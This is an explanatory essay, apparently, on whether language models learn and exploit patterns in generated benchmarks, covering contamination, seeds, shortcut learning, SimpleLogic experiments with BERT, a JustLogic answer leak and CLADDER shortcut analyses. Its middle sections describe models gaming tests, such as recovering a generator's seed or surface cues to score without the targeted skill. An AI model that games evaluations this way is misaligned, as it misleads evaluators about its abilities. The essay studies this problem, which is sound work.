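# Can AI models work out how a generated test was made, and exploit it?

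## What a test generator is and what a model can learn about it

Researchers compare AI models using benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with known answers, and report the share that each model gets right. Most benchmarks for large language models (systems such as ChatGPT and Claude, which learn from vast amounts of text) began as fixed lists of questions. For a growing number of benchmarks, a computer program now writes new questions on demand, so that memorising old answers doesn't help a model. But a model could still learn patterns in how the program writes questions, and score well on new ones without having the skill the test is meant to measure.

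### From fixed questions to generated ones

Early evaluators often took their questions from material written for people, such as college entrance exams, intelligence tests and textbook exercises. Many of these questions were public before anyone trained the models, as Clarke, Karn and colleagues recount in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), and developers collect enormous amounts of training text from the web. The result is contamination, a model's exposure to test questions, close variants of them or their source before the test. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists the common routes. Crawlers copy the benchmark's own files, blog posts and teaching materials reproduce the problems with their solutions, later training sets imitate the benchmark's format, and some developers deliberately add the questions to the training data to raise their leaderboard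 rankings.

Contamination is easiest to identify when a test question appears word for word in the training data. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination*, also count questions that reappear with different punctuation, synonyms or phrasing, but note that researchers disagree about whether this is contamination. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, looked for "semantic duplicates", training examples that share the logical core of a test question but are worded differently. They searched all of the later-stage training data of Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish its training data, and a 1% sample of the earlier data. They found at least one semantic duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python exercises, and for about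 76% of the problems in a benchmark taken from the programming contest site CodeForces. Of the filters that developers normally run, the best single one removed 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates, and all of them together removed under 1% of the MBPP duplicates.

Chen and colleagues describe the weaknesses of other methods evaluators have tried for protecting fixed tests. A benchmark can carry a unique marker string so that developers can find it and filter it out, but this depends on their willingness to do so. Keeping the answers secret makes it harder for outsiders to check the scoring. Writing new questions after a model's training data ends works better, but it takes constant human labour, and contest organisers tend to reuse problems. A program that writes questions can be run again with almost no effort. However, the subject must be formal enough for a computer to work out the right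 answer, so generated tests are mostly in mathematics, logic, probability and puzzles.

### How a generator makes a question

A generator is a program that produces test questions together with their correct answers. A very small one might use this template, a fixed question pattern with slots: "Ana has *x* apples and picks *y* more. Does she now have more than 10?" The program starts from a seed, a single number that fixes every "random" choice it will make. A pseudo-random number generator, a deterministic procedure that turns a seed into numbers that look random, then produces two whole numbers from 1 to 9. If these are 7 and 2, the program puts them in the slots, adds them, compares 9 with 10 and stores the answer "no". The finished question is called an instance.

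The same seed gives the same instances in the same order, which evaluators like because it lets others reproduce a result. Changing the seed gives a new test. In *PETRIBENCH*, Koussios, Jäger and colleagues (2026) generate every question of their reasoning benchmark from fixed seeds and publish the generator with the questions.

Another program, the verifier, decides whether to accept a model's reply. For Ana's apples, it only has to compare two words. But many puzzles have several valid solutions, so *ReSyn* (2026) pairs each question with a verifier that checks any proposed solution and returns pass or fail. A single verifier can check solutions to every instance of a puzzle.

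Real generators vary more than two numbers. *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) presents a library of more than 100 generators with verifiers. Some settings control difficulty, such as the number of nodes in a graph or the length of a word. Others control structure, such as the depth of a proof, or style, such as the names of variables. The library is mainly intended for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which trains a model on tasks whose answers a program checks. So the same kind of program produces both tests and training material, and a model may be trained on many thousands of instances from a generator long before an evaluator uses a similar one.

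Two tests from the same generator can share questions. The apple generator can make only 81 different questions, so if two evaluators each draw 20 distinct ones, they will share about five on average. Stojanovski and colleagues therefore overstate the case when they write that generation "eliminates memorization concerns by ensuring that no two generated instances are identical". Chen and colleagues propose measuring this overlap, which they call the collision rate, for any benchmark that renews its questions. Allowing more values in each slot quickly lowers the collision rate, but it doesn't fix a different weakness, which Clarke and colleagues describe as learning "a *generator's* intrinsic patterns". Any program that makes questions makes some kinds more often than others, and as Koussios and colleagues point out, a model could in principle recover part of that process instead of solving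 the problem. Chen and colleagues give a similar warning about publishing the output of rule-based generators, since a model trained on that output has trained on the same distribution that the test samples.

### Four kinds of knowledge about a generator

At the shallowest level, a model could know a surface regularity, which is a feature of the question that predicts the answer but doesn't make it correct. In the apple test, a large *x* tends to go with "yes". In other tests, the feature might be the length of the text, how often a word occurs, or the position of an option in a list.

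Knowing the template and its solution procedure helps a model more. After enough apple questions, it can ignore the story, add the two numbers and compare the sum with ten, which gives the right answer to every question the program can generate. Whether this is cheating depends on what the test is meant to measure. There is no problem if the evaluator wanted to measure addition, but the score is misleading if they wanted to measure understanding of word problems, and changing "picks" to "eats" would show that the model isn't using the story. Much of the argument over generated benchmarks is about how much credit a model should get for carrying out a procedure like this.

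A model could also learn the seed or other hidden values. Anyone with the generator's code and the seed can rerun the program and get the answers without reading the questions. A model with the same information could do this too, or it could recover something smaller, such as the order in which the program shuffled the answer options. Such knowledge can yield a perfect score without any understanding of the test's subject. It applies only to tests made with that seed, whereas a surface regularity or a procedure carries over to every new test from the same program.

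A model may also recognise which benchmark a question comes from. In the experiments in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (2024), even very small neural networks could accurately sort images by the dataset that contained them. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the technical report of a competition built on coloured grid puzzles, gives an example from a language model. The prompt held only arrays of whole numbers and mentioned neither the benchmark nor any colours, yet in its written reasoning the model called the number 3 green, as the benchmark does. Recognising the source can lead a model to use the right regularity or procedure, though it does not answer the question by itself. It is also a sign of earlier exposure to the benchmark.

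### Learned in training or inferred during the test

A model can learn any of the four in two ways. It may have absorbed them in training, or it may work them out during the test from the instances it is given, feedback on its earlier answers, or files and tools that the evaluator has left accessible. Only the second is reverse-engineering in the strict sense of examining something to find out how it works. The model that called 3 green gave no sign of investigating anything and had most likely seen the benchmark's data.

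If a model can learn from training how a benchmark's questions were made, then training it on a sample of them should raise its score on the rest. Spiesberger and colleagues tried this with MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning puzzles told as short stories. They trained Olmo 3 on half of the 250 puzzles, or on rewritten versions of that half, with worked solutions from a stronger model. Accuracy on the unseen half rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%, about the same as on the half used for training. Accuracy on a separate control set of detective puzzles stayed near 28%, but random guessing gets about 24% on those, so this is only weak evidence that nothing transferred. Memory of particular answers cannot explain the rise on unseen MuSR puzzles, so the model had learned something that the puzzles have in common.

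What a model learns from a generator can be useful outside the benchmark. In the same study, training on rewritten MBPP exercises also raised the score on a different programming benchmark, from 55% to 67%. Stojanovski and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on generated algebra, arithmetic and geometry tasks. Its score on MATH, a set of mathematics problems that their generators had not produced, rose from 48.5% to 58.2%, but its score on GSM8K, a benchmark of school word problems, rose by only half a point. A better score after training on a generator is therefore not enough to tell whether the model has learned a trick that works nowhere else, a real skill, or some of both.

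Inference during the test depends much more on how the test is run. A model that answers each apple question in a separate conversation has almost nothing to generalise from, because it sees only one instance at a time. It has a much better chance if it sees two hundred solved instances in a row, or if it can run code on the machine that holds the generator. To show that a model inferred something, an evaluator also has to rule out that the model already knew it. The cleanest way is to use a generator that nobody had published, or drawn public questions from, when the model's training ended.

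### Shortcut learning and the shortcut advantage

A shortcut is a way to reach the accepted answer without using the skill the test targets. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard account, which groups many odd failures of neural networks under this heading. In its toy example, a network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network does very well on new pictures with the same layout but drops to guessing when the shapes move, because it learned location rather than shape. Animals also use shortcuts. In one experiment, rats seemed to find their way through a maze by telling apart subtle colours, despite their poor colour vision, until the researchers found that the rats were smelling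 the paint. Geirhos and colleagues stress that no test drawn from the same source as the training data can reveal such a mistake, because the shortcut works there as well as the intended solution.

A generator that supplies both training and test questions creates this situation. The test instances are new, but they come from the same source, so any regularity in the training questions also holds in the test questions.

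The shortcut advantage measures how much surface features can help a model on a test. It is the best accuracy obtainable from those features minus the accuracy of always giving the most common answer. The subtraction is needed because a model that always answers "no" would score 90% on a test where 90% of the answers are "no", without using any clue from the questions.

In the apple test, *x* and *y* are equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 9, and the answer is "yes" when *x* + *y* exceeds 10. A predictor that uses only *x* does best by giving the more common answer among the nine possible questions with that value of *x*.

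| *x* | "Yes" is correct | "No" is correct | Better guess | Right out of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 9 | no | 9 |
| 2 | 1 | 8 | no | 8 |
| 3 | 2 | 7 | no | 7 |
| 4 | 3 | 6 | no | 6 |
| 5 | 4 | 5 | no | 5 |
| 6 | 5 | 4 | yes | 5 |
| 7 | 6 | 3 | yes | 6 |
| 8 | 7 | 2 | yes | 7 |
| 9 | 8 | 1 | yes | 8 |

Always saying "no" is right in 45 of the 81 cases, or 55.6%. Saying "yes" when *x* is 6 or more, and "no" otherwise, is right in 61, or 75.3%, and doesn't require adding *x* and *y*. The shortcut advantage of *x* alone is therefore 16 cases in 81, just under 20 percentage points. Hiding the seed would not help, because the seed only decides which of the 81 questions appear, and the rule doesn't depend on which ones do. Bigger numbers would not help either. If *x* and *y* run up to a million and the question is whether their sum exceeds 1,000,001, two tests will almost never share a question.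 But saying "yes" only when *x* is above 500,000 is right 75% of the time, against 50% for always saying "no", so the shortcut advantage rises to 25 points.

The measure depends on which features count as surface features. A simple linear classifier given both *x* and *y* can reach 100%, but only by weighting the two numbers equally and comparing their sum with a threshold, which is the addition the test asks for. A low score rules out only shortcuts that use the features someone tested, such as the simple counts that Koussios and colleagues checked in their own benchmark.

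A high figure does not show that any particular model uses the rule, either. A model that scores 95% on the apple test cannot be relying on *x* alone, because that rule gets only 75.3% of the full set of questions right. A model that scores 75% might be using the rule, or it might be adding and making mistakes a quarter of the time. We can tell which from the questions it gets wrong. The rule fails on exactly 20 questions, such as 7 + 2 and 4 + 8, whereas careless addition would cause errors on other questions too.

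## SimpleLogic: generated logic problems whose statistics give away the answer

The shortcut in the apple test is easy to see because the test has only 81 questions. In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) found the same kind of shortcut in generated logic problems, where nobody had planted any, and gave evidence that a trained model used one. The model was BERT, which Google released in 2018 and which is much smaller and simpler than current chatbots. Developers still use models like it for narrow tasks such as classifying texts. BERT reads a whole problem at once, passes it through a fixed number of layers and answers yes or no without writing out any reasoning. The experiment still matters because the generator is simple enough for us to see where its shortcuts come from.

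### The problems and a solver that fits inside BERT

SimpleLogic is Zhang and colleagues' class of logic problems, each consisting of facts, if-then rules and a query. Suppose the facts are that Alice is smart and cautious, and the rules are "if smart and cautious, then sad", "if sad, then quiet" and "if brave, then proud". The query "Alice is quiet?" is true, because the first rule gives "sad" and the second then gives "quiet". The query "Alice is proud?" is false, because nothing establishes that Alice is brave, and anything the facts and rules do not prove counts as false. Forward chaining, which applies every rule whose conditions hold and repeats this until nothing new appears, always gives the right answer.

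Each problem uses 5 to 30 adjectives from a list of 150, and their meanings don't affect the answer. It has at most four times as many rules as adjectives, and each rule has one to three conditions. The reasoning depth, roughly the number of steps needed to answer the query, ranges from 0 to 6.

Zhang and colleagues proved that a 12-layer BERT can represent a correct solver by setting its weights by hand. The first layer turns the text into a list of rules, and later layers each carry out one step of forward chaining. In each step, the attention mechanism, which lets one part of the input draw on others, retrieves a number for each of a rule's conditions. The number is at least 0.8 if the condition holds so far and at most 0.2 if it doesn't. The layer adds up the numbers for three conditions per rule, filling any gaps with conditions that always hold. The sum is at least 2.4 if all three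 hold and at most 2.2 if any fails, so a threshold between these values decides whether the conclusion follows. The hand-built model solved every problem up to depth 10, so any failure by a trained BERT on these problems comes from what it learned.

### Changing the sampling method

Over 99.99% of possible SimpleLogic problems have the maximum 30 adjectives and 120 rules, so choosing uniformly among them would be little use. Zhang and colleagues instead wrote two sampling methods. Rule-Priority draws the numbers of adjectives, facts and rules, generates that many of each at random, picks a query and works out its answer by forward chaining. Label-Priority chooses the answers first, marking each adjective true or false, and arranges the adjectives in layers. It then gives each adjective above the first layer a rule whose conditions come from the layer below and share its truth value. Finally,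 it adds random rules that don't contradict the marks.

Either method can produce any problem in the class, and a problem's correct answer doesn't depend on which one produced it. Zhang and colleagues generated 560,000 problems with each method, 80,000 at each depth, and held some back for testing. The table shows BERT's accuracy in percent. The last row is for a variant of Label-Priority that tends to allow more alternative proofs of the same query.

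| Training problems | Test problems | Depth 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-Priority | Rule-Priority | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.3 | 98.3 | 97.5 | 95.5 |
| Rule-Priority | Label-Priority | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.3 | 96.0 | 90.4 | 75.0 | 57.3 |
| Label-Priority | Label-Priority | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Label-Priority | Rule-Priority | 97.3 | 66.9 | 53.0 | 54.2 | 59.5 | 65.6 | 69.2 |
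| Both | Both | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.4 | 98.8 | 98.1 | 95.6 |
| Both | Label-Priority variant | 98.1 | 97.2 | 92.5 | 80.3 | 65.8 | 55.6 | 55.2 |

BERT solves nearly all new problems from the method it trained on, but does much worse on problems from the other method. When trained on both, it does well on both but fails on the variant. The fourth row is the oddest, because accuracy falls to 53% at depth 2 and then rises to 69% at depth 6. A model that followed the steps and sometimes made mistakes should do worse as the chains get longer.

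### Why the number of rules predicts the answer

Zhang and colleagues blame surface regularities, which they call statistical features. Their main example is the number of rules. The query is provable in 49.9% of Rule-Priority problems with 38 rules and 92.7% of those with 80. A predictor that only counted the rules would be right on more than nine in ten of the 80-rule problems.

With the adjectives and facts held fixed, more rules mean more provable queries. An extra rule can make an unprovable query provable, which changes its answer from false to true, but it can never make a provable query unprovable. For instance, adding the rule "if smart, then brave" to the example above makes "Alice is proud" provable, and "Alice is quiet" stays provable.

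This reasoning doesn't depend on the sampling method, so Zhang and colleagues expect the correlation in any collection of such problems not built to prevent it. They found it under Rule-Priority, Label-Priority and uniform sampling, but the pattern differed between them. A model that has learned how the number of rules relates to the answer under one method will therefore misjudge problems generated by another.

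Extra facts also make queries easier to prove, while longer rules make them harder, because a rule with three conditions applies less often than a rule with one. Such features can be combined, and some combinations may be too complicated for a person to think of.

To neutralise a feature, Zhang and colleagues discard problems until half of those at each value of the feature are provable. They also keep the spread of values and the size of the dataset unchanged, so they must generate many more problems than they use. For example, 90.8% of the Rule-Priority problems with 15 facts are provable. For the other 9.2% to make up half of the problems kept, the generator must produce about 5.5 times as many problems. If we also fix the average rule length within a narrow band, 97.5% are provable and the generator must produce 20 times as many. If we then fix the number of rules at 58, 99.1% are provable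 and the factor rises to 55.6. Some other combinations of values are even more lopsided. Zhang and colleagues conclude that removing all the features jointly is impractical, and that learning to reason from data is therefore difficult.

### Removing one feature

They did remove the number of rules as a clue, for problems with up to 80 rules, which make up 90% of the Rule-Priority set. This took 5.6 million generated problems and 20 hours on a 40-core machine. Going up to 110 rules would have taken about ten times as much.

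At depth 6, the BERT trained on ordinary Rule-Priority problems scored 95.5% on ordinary test problems and 88.3% on balanced ones, a drop of 7.2 points. A second BERT, trained on balanced problems, in which the number of rules gives almost no information about the answer, dropped only 2.6 points, from 97.0% to 94.4%. The first model's reliance on the number of rules is therefore the likely reason for most of its drop. Zhang and colleagues go too far when they write that the drop "can only be explained" by this reliance, because the second model's drop suggests that balanced problems are also somewhat harder in themselves.

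Balancing also helped when the sampling method changed. Accuracy on Label-Priority problems of depth 6 rose from 57.3% to 68.1%, but about three quarters of the original errors remained. Other features may account for these errors, or BERT may have only partly learned a reasoning procedure. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

### Must a model use these features?

The argument shows that nearly any collection of SimpleLogic problems contains shortcuts, but not that a trained model must rely on them. The hand-built solver works under every sampling method, and it would make fewer mistakes on the training problems than a model relying on correlations, because correlations almost never fully determine the answer. Experiments are needed to find out what a model learns in practice, and Zhang and colleagues tested only one kind of training, in which the model sees problems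 with one-word answers.

*Beyond Statistical Learning* (György, Lattimore and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical reason to believe the stronger claim. It proves that on some tasks no learner can reliably avoid a shortcut without an enormous number of random examples. In one case, the learner sees pairs of numbers, each *m* binary digits long, and must work out whether the hidden rule is "greater than" or "greater than or equal to". The two rules differ only when the numbers are equal, which happens in one random pair out of 2<sup>*m*</sup>. With 32 digits, the learner would need billions of examples to tell the rules apart. The proof shows that perfect accuracy can't be guaranteed with fewer examples. But a learner that settled on the wrong rule would make mistakes only on ties, so the proof gives no reason to expect anything like BERT's fall to 57%.

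György and colleagues' own experiment is evidence against the stronger claim. They trained versions of a small model, with the same general design as today's chatbots, on Rule-Priority problems. One version learned only the answers, while another learned to write out the forward-chaining steps first. The second scored 100% on Rule-Priority and 99.9% on Label-Priority, far better than the answer-only version. Writing out the steps probably helps because the model then only has to find a rule whose conditions are already on its list, and the total number of rules is of very little use in finding it.

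*The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (Vompa and Tammet, 2026) studies the harder case of models that must answer at once. To weaken the correlation between the features and the answer, its program builds a near copy of each problem with the opposite answer, for instance by removing a rule that the proof needs and adding a similar one that proves nothing. This doubles the data, whereas discarding problems could multiply the work by 55 or more. In Rule-Priority, the correlation between the number of rules and the answer fell from 0.277 to 0.019, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. The correlation for the number of rules that conclude the query, the most resistant of the ten features measured, fell from 0.486 to 0.131. The prohibitive amount of work that Zhang and colleagues calculated thus comes largely from discarding problems, and a generator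 can avoid much of it.

Some features remain. Among the near copies alone, problems with more rules tend to have *unprovable* queries (correlation −0.247). Vompa and Tammet note that a model that could tell copies from originals might learn a separate shortcut for each. They also found that earlier attempts to balance the difficulty of unprovable problems had left one such feature in place. In random problems, forward chaining tended to run out of new conclusions sooner when the query was unprovable.

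The effect of the near copies depended on whether the models also trained on written steps. For models that did, accuracy on Label-Priority problems when answering directly rose from 76.9% to 85.1%, with the amount of training data held equal. For models that trained on answers alone, accuracy on Rule-Priority problems fell by 27.5 points on average, and in the simplest set-up it fell from 87.9% to 55.7%, not far above guessing. Without the correlations, this model did not learn to reason instead. This is the best support for the pessimism of Zhang and colleagues, though it comes from very small models with eight layers.

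Accuracy also depends on the number of layers. Even when training included near copies and written steps, the eight-layer models got only about 60% of the depth-6 Label-Priority problems right when they answered directly. Models with 128 layers closed the gap between direct answers and written reasoning up to depth 6. A model may therefore score poorly after a change of sampling method because its procedure is too shallow, so a poor score doesn't prove that it relies on a shortcut.

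### Reasoning models and newer generators

Current reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Vompa and Tammet gave Rule-Priority and Label-Priority problems to several open models of about 30 billion parameters, without training them on the task. Qwen 3 scored above 90% on each kind when it wrote out its steps. When the models had to answer without writing out steps, accuracy on Label-Priority fell to chance from depth 2 onwards.

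In *Causal Reasoning Favors Encoders*, Roy, M and colleagues (2025) used SimpleLogic-style problems up to depth 11, once with ordinary adjectives and once with strings of random characters. GPT-5 answered every problem correctly in both versions. Roy and colleagues did not vary the sampling method, but a predictor that uses only correlations like those above could not get a perfect score on 7,200 problems. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 93% with adjectives and about 65% with random characters. Replacing the adjectives does not change the logic or the rule counts, so the drop probably reflects trouble with the random strings.

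Designers of newer generators try to block shortcuts. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) describes a generator that invents random names for each problem and makes a query unprovable by corrupting a randomly chosen axiom from its proof. Such precautions cover only the features that the designers thought of. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) designed *JustLogic* so that knowledge of the world would not help. Their generator fills logical arguments with unrelated sentences and asks whether a statement is true, false or uncertain. In a later revision, they report a leak: the statement comes from the argument when the answer is true or false, and from elsewhere when it is uncertain.

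A simple rule can exploit this by answering "uncertain" if the statement doesn't appear in the text, and otherwise using negating phrases to choose between true and false. It gets 71.8% right, against 35.0% for always answering "uncertain", so the shortcut advantage is at least 36.8 points. The rule beats six of the ten models tested. The first part of the rule is sound logic, since consistent premises that never mention a simple statement can neither prove nor refute it. The shortcut is to assume that the premises must settle any statement they do mention.

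Chen, Zhang and colleagues then re-scored the models on questions that a stronger version of this rule gets wrong. GPT-5.5's score fell from 88.8% to 83.2% and DeepSeek R1's from 80.9% to 66.2%, while human participants' score rose from 73.0% to 77.8%. The drops overstate how much the models used the shortcut, because few of these questions have the answer "uncertain", which models get right most often. Chen, Zhang and colleagues also warn that a developer could train a model on the public generator's templates and sampling patterns.

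## CLADDER: generated causal questions answered without the causal information

Zhang and colleagues trained BERT themselves, so they knew which generator its training problems came from. Outsiders rarely know this about commercial models, so they have to judge from a model's answers whether it has learned a generator's patterns. In October 2026, Clarke and colleagues tried to judge this for CLADDER, a widely used generator of questions about cause and effect. They conclude that the best models' high scores most likely come from superficial patterns learned from CLADDER's published data. Their experiments are strong evidence that a high CLADDER score doesn't prove causal reasoning, but much weaker evidence that these learned patterns explain the scores.

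### How CLADDER makes a question

Zhijing Jin and colleagues released CLADDER in 2023. It follows computer scientist Judea Pearl's "ladder of causation", which has three rungs. *CRAwDAD* (Vamosi and Forkert, 2025) illustrates them with coffee and exams. On the first rung, we ask whether students who drink more coffee tend to get better marks. On the second, we ask whether marks would improve if we made students drink coffee. On the third, we take Bob, who drank coffee and scored 85%, and ask whether he would have done worse without it. The answers can differ because, if hard-working students happen to drink more coffee, coffee drinkers will get better marks even if coffee does nothing.

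The generator starts with a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. Each cause or effect is a variable with two values, such as "the alarm rings" and "the alarm doesn't ring". The generator adds a set of probabilities, a type of question and a story that names the variables. A program called the causal engine then works out the answer, which is always yes or no, and templates turn everything into English.

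Xu, Lawrence and colleagues (2025), in *RE-IMAGINE*, give an example about a couple and their alarm clock. Whether the husband sets the alarm affects whether the wife sets it, and both affect whether it rings:

| Husband sets it | Wife sets it | Chance that it rings |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | 8% |
| no | yes | 54% |
| yes | no | 41% |
| yes | yes | 86% |

The wife sets the alarm 74% of the time if the husband doesn't, and 24% of the time if he does. The question is whether the husband makes the alarm more likely to ring, leaving aside his influence on his wife. The engine therefore keeps her chance of setting it at 74%, as if he hadn't set it, and computes 0.26 × (0.41 − 0.08) + 0.74 × (0.86 − 0.54) = 0.32. This is positive, so the answer is "yes".

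In another template, the question is whether the husband makes ringing more likely *through* his wife. With the same numbers, this effect is (0.24 − 0.74) × (0.54 − 0.08) = −0.23, so the answer is "no". A model has to both work out which effect the question is about and do the arithmetic.

CLADDER has ten types of question. Some of its stories contradict common sense, and others use invented words, as in "zory affects gwet". Jin and colleagues published 41,748 sample questions along with the generator. To avoid testing models on published questions, Clarke and colleagues generated 9,866 of their own, with up to 1,200 of each type. For three types, the generator could make fewer than 1,200 different questions, so they included every one. These types account for 1,466 questions, or 15% of the test, and the published samples may well contain many of them.

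### When comparing two numbers is the right method

Many CLADDER questions concern the average treatment effect, which is how much an outcome's probability would change if everyone received a treatment rather than no one. Clarke and colleagues found a rule that answers nearly all of these questions by comparing the first two probabilities in the text and checking whether the question says "increase" or "decrease". It works even though some of the questions contain seven probabilities. A similar rule works for questions about the effect of a treatment on those who received it.

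Whether this rule is a shortcut depends on the causal graph. Suppose that 58% of patients who take a drug recover, against 72% of those who don't. Blood pressure also matters:

| Blood pressure | Share of drug takers | Share of others | Recovery with drug | Recovery without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80% | 20% | 50% | 40% |
| Normal | 20% | 80% | 90% | 80% |

If the drug itself raises blood pressure, comparing 58% with 72% is correct, and the drug does harm overall. But if doctors mostly gave the drug to patients who already had high blood pressure, the comparison is misleading. The drug then raises the chance of recovery by 10 points in both blood-pressure groups, and takers do worse only because more of them had high blood pressure to begin with. In this case blood pressure is a confounder, a common cause of the treatment and the outcome. The numbers are the same in both cases, but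 the right answer changes from "no" to "yes".

He, Huang and colleagues (2026) state the general condition in *Uncovering Hidden Correctness in LLM Causal Reasoning via Symbolic Verification*. It comes from Pearl's do-calculus, a set of rules for reasoning about interventions. In its simplest form, we erase every arrow that leads out of the treatment. If nothing then connects the treatment to the outcome, the probability of the outcome among treated people is the same as it would be if we treated everyone. So in a graph without confounders, a causal reasoner should compare the two probabilities. Only a question with a confounder could show whether a model that does this understands why it works.

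Models also didn't need to train on CLADDER to learn the comparison. A June 2023 version of GPT-4, which predates the benchmark's publication that December, got 98.5% of the average-treatment-effect questions right. OLMo-3.1-32B, which Clarke and colleagues consider unlikely to have seen CLADDER's data, got 97.3%.

Other regularities in CLADDER's code are harder to defend. In one set of stories, causes nearly always push their effects in the same direction, so knowing the story is often enough to predict the answer. The worst case is a type of question about collider bias, which arises when we look only at cases that share an effect of two causes. In Vamosi and Forkert's example, talent and hard work both help students get into elite institutions. Among admitted students, the two have a correlation of −0.66, because those with less talent usually had to work harder to get in. The question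 is whether talent affects how hard these students work, and the answer is "no". CLADDER's code doesn't use the correlation to decide this. It always gives "no" as the answer when the question is whether one cause affects the other, and "yes" when the question is whether it does *not*.

Clarke and colleagues also object that the answer is always the same when a question asks for the effect of one such cause on the other, because the graph has no path between them. But using the graph to work out that there is no effect is causal reasoning, and a fairly basic part of what the benchmark should test.

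### A random forest that never sees the graph

To test how well surface features predict the answers, Clarke and colleagues trained a random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote on each answer. Its inputs were the question's length, a few of the probabilities in the question, comparisons and products of those probabilities, and whether the text contained certain words and phrases, such as "increase" or "not". It had no information about the graph or the names of the variables. They repeatedly trained it on nine tenths of the questions and tested it on the rest, and it got 86.8% right.

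The table compares it with GPT-5.5, first answering at once and then with reasoning switched on. All figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Type of question | Random forest | GPT-5.5, direct | GPT-5.5, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| How likely an event is overall | 93.8 | 82.8 | 98.9 |
| Whether two events are correlated | 90.4 | 70.5 | 94.2 |
| How two causes are related once we know their effect | 92.2 | 97.4 | 98.3 |
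| Collider bias | 100.0 | 56.9 | 94.5 |
| Average treatment effect | 96.8 | 96.2 | 99.6 |
| Effect on those who were treated | 99.0 | 81.6 | 88.6 |
| How to adjust for a confounder | 62.2 | 82.4 | 92.4 |
| Direct effect, as in the alarm example | 81.2 | 80.2 | 89.6 |
| Indirect effect, through another variable | 81.5 | 79.0 | 93.3 |
| What would have happened under fixed rules | 48.6 | 70.1 | 94.0 |
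| All questions | 86.8 | 81.4 | 94.7 |

A random forest can match a score of 85% on CLADDER, so that score alone isn't enough to show causal reasoning. But this doesn't show that GPT-5.5 uses the same cues as the forest, and the results by question type suggest that it doesn't. A model that had learned CLADDER's patterns should do best where they are most reliable. On questions about the effect of treatment on those who were treated, the forest gets 99.0%, but none of the GPT models tested scored above 88.6%. On collider bias, where a single "not" determines the answer, GPT-5.5 got only 56.9% when answering directly, and the newer GPT-5.6 Sol got 69.7% even with reasoning. GPT-5.5 with reasoning also scored 94.0% on questions with fixed rules, where the forest did no better than chance.

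The open model DeepSeek-R1 made the same kind of mistake in one of the debates that Vamosi and Forkert staged between pairs of models. It took the correlation of −0.66 as proof that talent affects hard work, and changed its answer only after Qwen3 pointed out the selection effect. A model that had learned the fixed answer to collider questions would have given it from the start. Across the 10,112 questions in the version of CLADDER that Vamosi and Forkert used, such debates raised DeepSeek-R1's accuracy from 78.0% to 87.5%.

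An earlier study seems to contradict the random forest result. *Leaving the barn door open for Clever Hans* (Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues, 2024) trained simple classifiers to predict the answers in 19 benchmarks, mostly from counts of words and word pairs. It measured success with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect prediction. When two answers are equally common, a kappa of 0.2 means 60% accuracy. The classifiers scored above 0.2 on nine benchmarks and above 0.6 on a few. However, Clarke and colleagues interpret the results as showing that CLADDER was among the benchmarks least open to such shortcuts.

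Both findings can be true, because the two groups used different features. Word counts don't show which of two probabilities is larger. The classifiers of Pacchiardi and colleagues also gave each feature a fixed weight and added up the results, which doesn't work for CLADDER's main shortcut. If the second probability is larger, the answer is "yes" when the question says "increase" and "no" when it says "decrease", so neither feature predicts the answer by itself. A random forest can combine the two, and Clarke and colleagues had already compared the probabilities for it. CLADDER's answers are therefore hard to predict from the words alone, but much easier to predict from the words and numbers together.

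### Did commercial models learn from the published data?

Clarke and colleagues next trained four open models on CLADDER's published questions, with yes/no answers but no worked solutions, and tested them on the fresh ones. Before training, the models scored 52.1% (Qwen2.5-3B), 55.3% (OLMo-3-7B), 55.7% (Llama-3.1-8B) and 63.9% (OLMo-3.1-32B). All four scored above 80% after training on 2,000 examples and above 94% after 16,000.

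So a developer who trains a model on CLADDER's data can expect a high score on new questions from the generator. What the models learned is less clear. The largest has ten times as many parameters as the smallest, but they improved at about the same rate, which Clarke and colleagues take as a sign that the patterns they learned were superficial. But a few formulas cover most of CLADDER, and 16,000 examples might be enough for even a small model to learn to approximate them.

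It is also unclear whether commercial models have had such training, and the evidence for it is circumstantial. Clarke and colleagues point out that more than 20 other evaluations have used CLADDER data, that many copies are online, and that newer models score higher. But newer models are better at most kinds of reasoning, so the trend would look similar without any exposure. The most direct evidence they mention is that other researchers noticed OpenAI's o4-mini producing text in CLADDER's style without being asked.

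The open models' results are a reason for doubt. The 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3 scored close to chance, even though OLMo 3 came out about two years after CLADDER. A benchmark can evidently be on the public web for two years without a new model doing well on it.

CLADDER's published data includes an "easy" set, in which each story's causes act in consistent directions, and a "hard" set, which reverses those directions. A model that had memorized the answer for each story would do badly on one of the two, but GPT-5.5 with reasoning scored 94.2% on the easy set and 94.5% on the hard one. It scored about the same on the sets with invented words and with stories that defy common sense. It must therefore be getting its answers largely from the numbers and wording of each question, whether by a proper calculation or by a comparison like the one above.

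### Deleting information that the answer depends on

If a model solves a question by reasoning, removing essential information should reduce its score to chance. A 2018 study described by Pacchiardi and colleagues trained a model on shortened questions without the information needed to answer them, and the model still beat chance. The study measured how well a model could learn to guess a dataset's answers without that information. Clarke and colleagues instead gave shortened questions to already trained models to learn what those models rely on.

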